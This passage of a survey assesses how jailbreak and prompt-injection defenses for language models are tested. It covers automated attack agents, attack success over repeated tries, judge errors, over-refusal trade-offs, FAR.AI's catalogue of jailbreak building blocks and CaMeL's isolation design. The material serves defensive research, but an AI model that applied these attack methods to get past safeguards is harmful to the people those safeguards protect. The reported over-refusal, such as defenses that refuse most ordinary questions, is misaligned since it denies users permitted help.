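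Anthropic's classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain, rather than every jailbreak. Red-teamers, who try to break a system on its developer's behalf, spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None of them found a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on most of the test questions. But Anthropic tested the later version mainly with automated attacks. That version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

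*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor. The first version judged replies in isolation, which attackers could exploit, so the new one reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. The system also uses linear probes, very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal state.

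Together, these changes cut computation by a factor of 40 compared with running the new conversation-reading classifier, not the 2025 system, on everything. The refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

This is a much better record than that of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, but the two tests had different criteria for a successful attack. An attack that got seven detailed answers out of eight would not have counted against Anthropic's system, whereas a single harmful action counted on AgentDojo. The search attack also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a company can keep private. And Anthropic organized the tests of its own product. Even so, thousands of hours of motivated human effort are far better evidence than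 a fixed list of prompts, and the added refusals and computation are low enough for everyday use. Automated attacks have since broken deployed classifier safeguards as well.

### AI agents that write the attacks

Human testing of this kind takes a lot of work, and few researchers specialize in breaking defenses. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break defenses for image classifiers. They collected 51 working implementations of published defenses, plus 24 simplified ones from a course. The agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images and had to return altered images within the usual perturbation budget. An attack succeeded if it cut the defense's accuracy to less than half its clean value.

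The best agent in the first version of the study broke 21% of the real defenses. A different model did best on the student exercises and broke 75% of them, but it broke only 13% of the real defenses. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

The agents failed at several stages. Of the 51 real defenses, the best agent got 31 to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Old software was a common obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. The agents also never found a correct fix for obfuscated gradients, which can be computed but don't guide the attack in a useful direction, although researchers had published the remedies in 2018.

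Newer models improved on this within months. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents also improved attacks on language models, starting with more than 30 existing algorithms and repeatedly writing and testing new ones without human help. Their best algorithm reached an ASR of 100% against Meta SecAlign on 50 prompt-injection tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. On an open safeguard model from OpenAI, the agents' algorithms reached 80%, while existing ones stayed below 50%.

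Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse when they started without the library of earlier attacks. Known methods can still be enough to break defenses, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 when they used well-known techniques to break all thirteen defenses they studied. The agents used unrelated models to develop the algorithm that beat Meta SecAlign, so a better generic attack broke the defense before anyone had tailored one to it. *Claudini* argues that every new defense should at least be tested against agents like these.

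*AutoDojo* (2026) does tailor its attacks, using a language model to rewrite injections in response to feedback from each defense. With the same number of tries for every method, it succeeded 33.4% of the time against a defense called DataFilter, compared with 5.7% for the best earlier attack. Against PIGuard it succeeded 28.0% of the time, up from 18.1%. Both rates are far below the 71% of Nasr and colleagues, but *AutoDojo* used different tests and only six rounds of improvement, and it succeeded only 52.4% of the time with no defense.

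Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and this still holds for a fixed program such as AutoAttack. But an agent can read a defense's code and write a new attack in response. Results since 2025 show that agents can do this for some defenses, though not yet that they can do it reliably. When an agent breaks a defense, it proves with little effort that the defense is not robust. A failed attack is inconclusive, because the agent may have been stuck on an old software library.

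Some newer papers run automated adaptive attacks on their own defenses. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, optimized AutoDojo and two other attacks separately against each defense it compared. *RATION* (2026), another agent defense, gave two iterative attacks a description of the defense, feedback after every attempt and up to 200 runs per task. This is a far more serious test than most of the twelve defenses originally faced. Such testing is not yet standard everywhere. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of defenses for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. One of the defenses it reviews was tested with a single fixed instruction aimed at the guard, and another with no tailored attack.

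## What a jailbreak score depends on: attempts, turns, judges and refusals

A defense's attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many tries the attacker gets, whether the attacker can learn from earlier replies, which judge scores the replies, and how often the defense is allowed to refuse. Papers differ in these choices, and each choice can change which of two defenses looks better.

### Attempts

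Some papers report the share of individual tries that succeed, while others report the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N tries succeeds, often written ASR@N. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, ASR@N is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for repeated attacks on randomized image defenses.

In a hypothetical example, defense A always fails on 10% of requests and never fails on the rest, while defense B gives a harmful reply to any request 2% of the time. With one try per request, A's ASR is 10% and B's is 2%. With 100 tries, A's ASR is still 10%, but B's is 87%.

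The ranking of two undefended models similarly reversed with more attempts when Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, attacked them with SequentialBreak, which hides a harmful request among other prompts. Each run tried three templates once each. On average, a run succeeded on 52% of 100 requests for Vicuna and 74% for Llama 2. After 12 runs, the attack had succeeded on all 100 requests for Vicuna and 97 for Llama 2. Two filters placed in front of Vicuna also swapped ranks, but the difference was so few requests that it could be chance.

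A test with no successes at all proves less than it seems to. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 independent tries and every one fails. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the rate at which 1,000 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.3\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who also has 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the developer would need about 58,000 tries without a success.

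The arithmetic assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but some requests are much easier to break than others. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average rate is 1%, and 100 tries per request still break only 1% of requests, while the formula gives 63%. Tries on a single request may also depend on each other. Repeating a prompt is useless if the model always answers it the same way, an attacker who learns from failures does better over time, and a company that blocks suspicious accounts can cut the attack short.

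Measured results show the effect of these differences between requests. *Best-of-N jailbreaking* randomly changes letters and capitals in a request and tries again. The paper that introduced it, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), found that ASR roughly followed a power law across many models:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b}$$

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that if success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after a large number of tries N is about aN⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants. With b = 0.4, ten times as many tries leave about 40% as many requests unbroken, because the easy requests are broken early and the remaining ones take much longer.

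Feng and colleagues tested their predictions with up to 1,000 tries on each of 159 HarmBench requests. A common shortcut is to measure each request's success rate over 100 tries and put it into the formula for independent tries, but this treats a request with no successes so far as unbreakable. For random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the shortcut predicted an ASR of 77% after 1,000 tries, and Feng and colleagues predicted 89%. The measured ASR was 93%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, their average error was 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut.

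On a single try, random letter changes were less successful at jailbreaking GPT-4.1-mini than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes. By 15 tries they had overtaken it, and after 1,000 their attack success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Researchers still disagree about exactly how success rates grow with the number of tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the growth does not follow a clean power law, and suggests that the faster growth others saw at many tries comes from the limited size of the test sets.

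Repeating a harmful request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, which makes replies very random, and got a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. In another experiment, the ASR per try stayed near 20% for most temperatures, while the ASR after 49 tries rose with temperature. Two defenses tested at different temperatures may therefore differ in ASR@N because of the temperatures rather than the defenses.

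### Turns and feedback

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures what an attacker gains from seeing earlier replies. In each of 21 scenarios, the defending model has a task and a rule to keep, such as not revealing a password. An attacking model writes an input, reads the reply, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The defending model starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

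| Defending model | ASR, first round only | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. A test of only the first round would have shown almost no difference between the three models, but over 15 rounds Gemini was about twice as easy to break as Opus. The attack success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

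The extra tries alone do not explain the increase. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave two attackers 15 tries each but let only one see its earlier inputs and the replies. That attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the other succeeded in none.

Giving the defending model a memory had the opposite effect, cutting ASR from 57% to 31%. Rewriting the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation lowered it further, to 15%. Li and colleagues' human testers usually succeeded over several turns, so these results don't show that conversations generally favor the defender. The attacking models may have been bad at long conversations. Researchers should therefore state whether a "turn" means another message in the same conversation or a fresh session.

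Replaying attacks saved from one model, instead of generating new ones for each model, also tends to make other models look safer than they are. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, which worked again on the original model 67% of the time but on a different model only 12%. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had worked on Gemini also worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

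The scenario can reverse which model appears more robust. In a larger test of password protection, attackers broke Opus in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. In a paper-review task where the attack was a forged instruction, they broke Gemini in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. Adding a paragraph that told the model to trust its original task over later additions cut successful attacks in the review task from 13 of 45 to 0, but left them at 18 of 45 in the password task.

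### Judges

A simple automatic judge looks for common refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a successful jailbreak, even if the reply is gibberish or off topic. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, instead has a language model decide whether a reply refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0). The judge also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, giving s and c from 1 to 5. The score runs from 0 to 1:

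$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A vague reply that doesn't refuse but gets 2 on both scales scores 0.25, while any refusal scores 0.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on 50 requests per model. One looked for refusal phrases, one was a trained classifier, and one was the language model Qwen3 following StrongREJECT's instructions, with any score above 0.5 counting as a success.

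| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction), three models | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAIR on Llama 2 | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 96% | 44% | 34% |

The translation attack ranked first of eight attacks with two of the judges and last with Qwen3. Many of its apparent successes were useless. Of 50 replies from Vicuna that Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand, 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier gave DeepInception no successes, so it was not simply more lenient than Qwen3. Under PAIR, the classifier and Qwen3 also disagreed about which model was safer. When results were averaged over all attacks, the order of the models did not reverse. Nobody systematically checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels.

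Chouldechova and colleagues show how judge errors can bias a comparison. Let q be the true ASR, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as harmful. On average,

$$\text{measured ASR} = t\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One system scores 46% and the other 60% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on them. These figures imply that the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed ones (f) as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

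Such errors can make the weaker defense look stronger. In an invented example, defense A refuses clearly and has a true ASR of 8%. Defense B has a true ASR of 2% and turns the other 98% of replies into gibberish. The judge labels 90% of harmful replies as harmful, along with 10% of the gibberish, but none of the refusals. The measured ASR is then 7.2% for A and 11.6% for B.

False positives also build up over repeated tries. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag at least one of 100 such replies about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. On a single try, no judge counted any request as a successful jailbreak. After 100 tries, the refusal-phrase judge counted 100% of requests as successful, the classifier 80% and Qwen3 50%. One of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal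 reading.

Better judges still make many mistakes. Luo and Han labeled 500 replies and compared four automatic judges with their labels. The HarmBench judge did best, with 82% accuracy on undefended models and 90% on defended ones. The undefended sample seems to have included the most doubtful cases, which may explain the gap. But a judge that really is more accurate on one group could distort a before-and-after comparison even if the defense did nothing. Readers can't detect this from one overall accuracy figure, so a paper should report t and f separately for each defense.

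### Refusals and cost

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of 11 defenses on six open models. It used XSTest, which contains plainly unsafe requests and safe ones that sound dangerous, along with ordinary user questions and ability tests. The table shows some of the results for Mistral 7B, counting only full refusals.

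| Defense | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe XSTest requests refused | Ordinary questions refused | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 44% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% |

Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering, was the safest by a wide margin, but mainly because it refused most requests of any kind. Intention Analysis, which first asks the model what the user intends, refused few ordinary questions but severely reduced its math accuracy. Refusal rates alone would not show that loss. The effects varied by model. On Llama 3.1, Self-Defend refused only 4.4% of ordinary questions and left math accuracy unchanged.

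Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based checks such as the perplexity filter for general-purpose assistants, because these preserve accuracy and need little compute. But in their own tests the filter refused over 40% of ordinary questions on every model, which makes the recommendation hard to accept. They also tested plain unsafe requests instead of jailbreaks, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence of how well the defenses stop an attack. This is especially unfair to SmoothLLM, which is designed to block optimized suffixes. Its overhead is a more general problem, since it raised delay and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1.

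A low ASR may also come from the underlying model. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defenses on six open models with publicly available jailbreaks. Within each type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense. One defense, which randomly changes characters, raised ASR. Papers should therefore report the same model's score without the defense, using the same attack and number of tries.

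Luo and Han report these drawbacks alongside ASR. They measure answer quality by how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The table lists four of their combinations of filters and prompts.

| Defense | Average cut in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added model size | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion weights | −0.02 s |
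| Two input and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
| The same structure with different input filters | 98.2% | −14.3% | 30.1 billion | 1.97 s |

The last combination has the lowest ASR by less than a point, but it lowers answer quality much more than the one above it. Usefulness also needs more than one measure. On GPT-5.4-mini, the combination with the safety reminder raised answer quality by 1.4% but refused 7.6% of safe XSTest requests, while the undefended model refused none.

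The fairest way to compare filters with adjustable thresholds is to set them to the same refusal rate on harmless requests. Suppose, using invented figures, that filter A has an ASR of 5% and refuses 10% of harmless requests, while filter B has an ASR of 12% and refuses 1%. If A's ASR rises to 20% when its designers lower its refusal rate to 1%, B is the better filter at that refusal rate. Delay and compute use should appear in separate columns, because a company running a chatbot and one screening a few high-risk requests will weigh them differently.

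### When two scores can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of ASRs is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is that both scores estimate comparable quantities, with the same definition of success, kind of request, conditions for the attacker and way of combining tries. They liken breaking this condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, a mismatch that adding patients would not fix. The second is that the requests and the judge validly measure what the researchers mean by success.

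Their main example of the first problem is a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 replies per request to find a success, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time. A fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during its search.

Requests labeled harmful can be harmless. One set of 160 such requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. A defense can lower its ASR on a set like this by refusing harmless questions.

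Such problems are hard to fix afterwards unless researchers have recorded every attempt. Ulurmak and Kurban also call for attempt budgets set in advance, so that researchers can't choose the number that best suits their defense. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, so that readers can see where two curves cross.

Even two comparable ASRs can both be far too low if the attack was weak.

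The comparison in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* is only partly fair. Luo and Han sorted 19 attacks into categories and gave every attack in a category the same number of queries to the target, from 5 for simple templates to 80 for attacks that use a second language model. An attack with many variants therefore repeated each one fewer times. They also tested plain requests with the same budgets. On Vicuna, repeating plain requests 80 times succeeded on 98% of requests, while the best of the four attacks in the 80-query category succeeded on 91%.

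The equal budgets cover only queries to the target, not the attacker's other computation, and they differ between categories. All attacks were single-turn, and most defense tests used Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because attacks on the leading models almost never succeeded in trial runs. More seriously, Luo and Han used undefended models to choose their five main attacks and did not adapt them to each defense, arguing that choosing attacks for each defense could look like cherry-picking. A real attacker would choose attacks to suit the defense, as Nasr and colleagues did. The large cuts in ASR are therefore evidence of resistance to known attacks, not to an attacker who studies the defense.

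The headline measure also averages the percentage reduction in attack success rate over all five attacks, while an attacker would pick the most effective one. A pair of output filters reduced the attack success rate by 83.7% on average over the two main models, yet SequentialBreak still succeeded on 56 of 100 requests on Vicuna.

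## 2025 and 2026: rival standards for jailbreak-defense claims

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. Testers can check this by telling skilled attackers how the safeguards work and seeing whether the attackers get through. They can also run the same fixed attacks on every company's chatbot and compare the scores, or estimate how much money or expert time it takes to break the safeguards. For some narrower claims, engineers can design the system so that an attack cannot work, whatever the attacker writes. All four approaches had serious supporters by 2026, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

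### The strongest attacker who knows the defense

The best argument for adaptive testing is the record of broken defenses. One working prompt refutes a claim of robustness, even if the defense has blocked many generic prompts. Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked had looked strong until those attacks.

Companies have started to automate this kind of testing. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test.

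The main objection is that the score depends on the attackers as much as on the defense. If one company pays for 3,000 hours of attacks and another pays for 30, the second will probably report the better result. There is also no obvious point to stop testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for adaptive prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

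Supporters can reply that testers should publish how much effort they put into the attack along with the result. That makes a claim about one system meaningful, but it doesn't help a customer choose among ten systems, each attacked by a different team.

### A fixed test for every system

Customers can compare models directly when all of them are given the same test, but not when each has its own red-teaming exercise. The security company Gray Swan runs the same chemical and biological weapons tests on 54 models and reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chemical figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026.

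A test that is the same for every system can't adapt to any of them. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, had the same weakness. Once a test's questions are public, developers can also train a model on them.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through public contests, which keeps the attacks current. In a contest that ended on November 27, 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. The company also lists results for a model protected by Cygnet, so it is partly evaluating its own product. Even a low success rate per attempt doesn't make a model safe, because at 1.4%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

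Common tests also differ in what they reward. The industry group MLCommons released a jailbreak benchmark whose main measure is the "Resilience Gap", the drop in a model's safety under attack, as described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In an invented example, model A gives safe replies 99% of the time normally and 90% under attack, while model B goes from 60% to 58%. B has the smaller gap but is far less safe, because it was already giving many unsafe replies without an attack.

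Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) averages a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of similar harmless requests it answers, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. The average gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. That is a value judgment, and someone running a chemistry course might reasonably choose a different weighting.

Agents can act as well as talk, so tests of them need a different definition of failure. The evaluation company Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations and ran each request five times. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* that the models complied in about 15% of runs, and that the average rose to 28.8% over five tries. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had taken an action. A judge who read only the final reply would have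 counted those cases as safe. The requests contained no jailbreaks, so the figures measure how willing the models were to help rather than how well they resist an attack.

### The price of a break

People rate safes by how many minutes a skilled burglar with good tools needs to open them, because any safe will open eventually. The argument for measuring the resources a jailbreak requires is similar. If every model can be broken, defenses should be judged by whether breaking the model takes more resources than most attackers have.

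Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported such measurements in expert time in a talk summarized in *State of Jailbreaks*. His team could break every system it tested, but getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Reporting only an ASR of 100% at both dates would have hidden that progress. More capable models were not much harder to break, which suggests that the gains came from work on safeguards.

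However, the effort needed to find a jailbreak doesn't show how hard it is to use. An attacker may spend 7 hours finding one and then post it, so that everyone who reads the post can use it in a minute. Finding jailbreaks also gets easier as attack tools improve. Supporters can reply that when jailbreaks are hard to find, fewer circulate and the developer has more time to fix each one, but this works only if the developer notices and fixes them quickly.

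Cost also doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak allows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity rating modeled on the one used for software flaws. The rating is based on the capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, combined a fixed test with a price. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested flagship models from four companies in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

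They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 ways of disguising the text, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. There are more than 10⁸ valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

Each combination then went through three rounds, separately for every model and domain:

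1. Try it on 8 harmful requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if it again works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain, and call it a universal jailbreak if it passes 75%.

The threshold is over 75% in the results section and at least 75% in the methods section, a difference that matters only for a jailbreak that works on exactly 54 requests. Half of the requests ask for specific technical information without stating a motive, and the other half are plainly harmful.

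| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert made a larger difference than the raw counts suggest, because the expert pool was half the size of the random pool. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert ones. For Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

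A combination counts in the table if it passes the bar in any one domain. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless says a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain. The attack may have extracted some harmful biological information while scoring below the 75% bar, but the sentence implies more than the full results support.

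### What the judge missed

GPT-5.4-mini scored every reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three thresholds to count as a successful attack. The researchers compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 replies and reexamined the disagreements. The model's verdicts matched the final labels 89.0% of the time. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

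The misses make the 75% bar much harder to reach than it looks. If q is a jailbreak's true success rate and these error rates apply evenly, a measured rate of 75% requires

$$0.764\,q + 0.023\,(1-q) = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 98\%$$

In biology, the judge missed 33% of successful attacks and flagged no failed ones. At those rates, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fail to count as universal. This estimate is rough because the researchers deliberately balanced most of the sample between attacks the judge had counted as successes and as failures. Ten expert combinations passed the biology bar on the older Grok 4.3, so the error can't always be this large. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks in the random search is weak evidence of robustness.

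Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the errors don't affect comparisons between models. This is plausible for Grok and Gemini, since the judge missed 23.0% and 24.7% of successes on the versions they checked. They couldn't check this for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the 200 replies they labeled from older versions contained no successful attacks. The judge's errors alone are very unlikely to explain the large difference in the table.

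### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 is the total amount spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks they produced, so the whole search cost about $3,700. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. The researchers therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before finding the first:

$$\text{cost} = \bar c\,\left[K_1 + \bar s\,(K_2-K_1)\right]\cdot\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R$$

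Here c̄ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens each of the n combinations on K₁ = 8 requests, and a share s̄ of the combinations go on to a full test on K₂ = 103 requests. The chance that combination v passes both tests is w_v. R is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and larger if they are near-copies.

In a hypothetical example, an attempt costs $0.02 and a tenth of the combinations pass the screen. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average, or $0.35. If one in 50 combinations is universal, the search costs $17.50, or $52.50 if near-copies raise R to 3.

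By this measure, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The prices therefore depend heavily on the attacker's method, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. The figures cover only queries and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

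For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finding a universal jailbreak this way is estimated, with 95% confidence, to cost at least $14,200 if one exists. The figure is the same for Grok and Gemini in biology. Since the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per attempt, it looks more like a shared cap than a measurement of any one model.

### Why a pass is only a floor

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop known or easily found jailbreaks of these types from reliably producing usable help in the five domains. Other companies have publicly described suitable defenses and use them in their products, so a developer whose model fails has little excuse. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard.

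A failure is informative because it comes with a working jailbreak, although the judge checked replies only for detail and relevance, not correctness. A pass shows much less, because even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, by the same arithmetic as for 1,000 failed tries. In a space of 10⁸ combinations, that could mean as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

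More importantly, the test leaves out every attack that adapts to its target. Even the follow-up messages are fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would cost too much. They also write that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the models that pass it. It also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

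FAR.AI likewise describes a pass as a minimum standard, not a certificate of security. The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Google have released new flagship models since the July tests, and FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release.

### Guarantees by design

CaMeL (2025) takes a different approach to prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the latest invoice to an accountant. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

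1. One model reads the user's request, but none of the user's e-mails, and writes a short program: find the invoice, look up the accountant's address, send the file.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mails and extracts the pieces of data that the program needs.
3. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, runs the steps and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
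4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy and blocks the action if it breaks a rule.

An e-mail with instructions to forward all files to a stranger can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the e-mail. It might trick the second model into returning a false address, but the label would show that the address came from an untrusted e-mail, and the policy could then block the message. The security argument doesn't depend on a model recognizing the attack, so cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker.

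That is a much stronger kind of claim than a low ASR, but it covers less. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because there the user is the attacker and CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. It also protects only the assistant's actions, so a malicious e-mail can still make a summary misleading. CaMeL also treats an attacker's text as trusted if the user pastes it into a request.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, and developers have to rewrite an existing assistant to use it. The design is poorly suited to tasks whose steps depend on the data, such as "do whatever this e-mail asks". CaMeL's designers also demonstrated side channels, which leak information without breaking a rule. For example,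 if a program visits a web page once for every unpaid bill, the page's owner can count the bills.

Narisetty and colleagues object that supporters of such designs rely mostly on tests with fixed attacks, the kind that made the twelve defenses look strong. This objection is weaker against a property that follows from the design than against a trained filter, because there is no classifier to fool. It is still a good reason to test every assumption behind the argument, including those about the policy, the labels and the code.

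They ran such a test on Progent, another system that checks an assistant's actions against rules. With a small open model, Progent cut the ASR of fixed injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. The researchers call this one small data point, and it may be even weaker evidence than that. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the fixed attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse was probably a poor one.

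### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act does not specify how strong the attacker must be.

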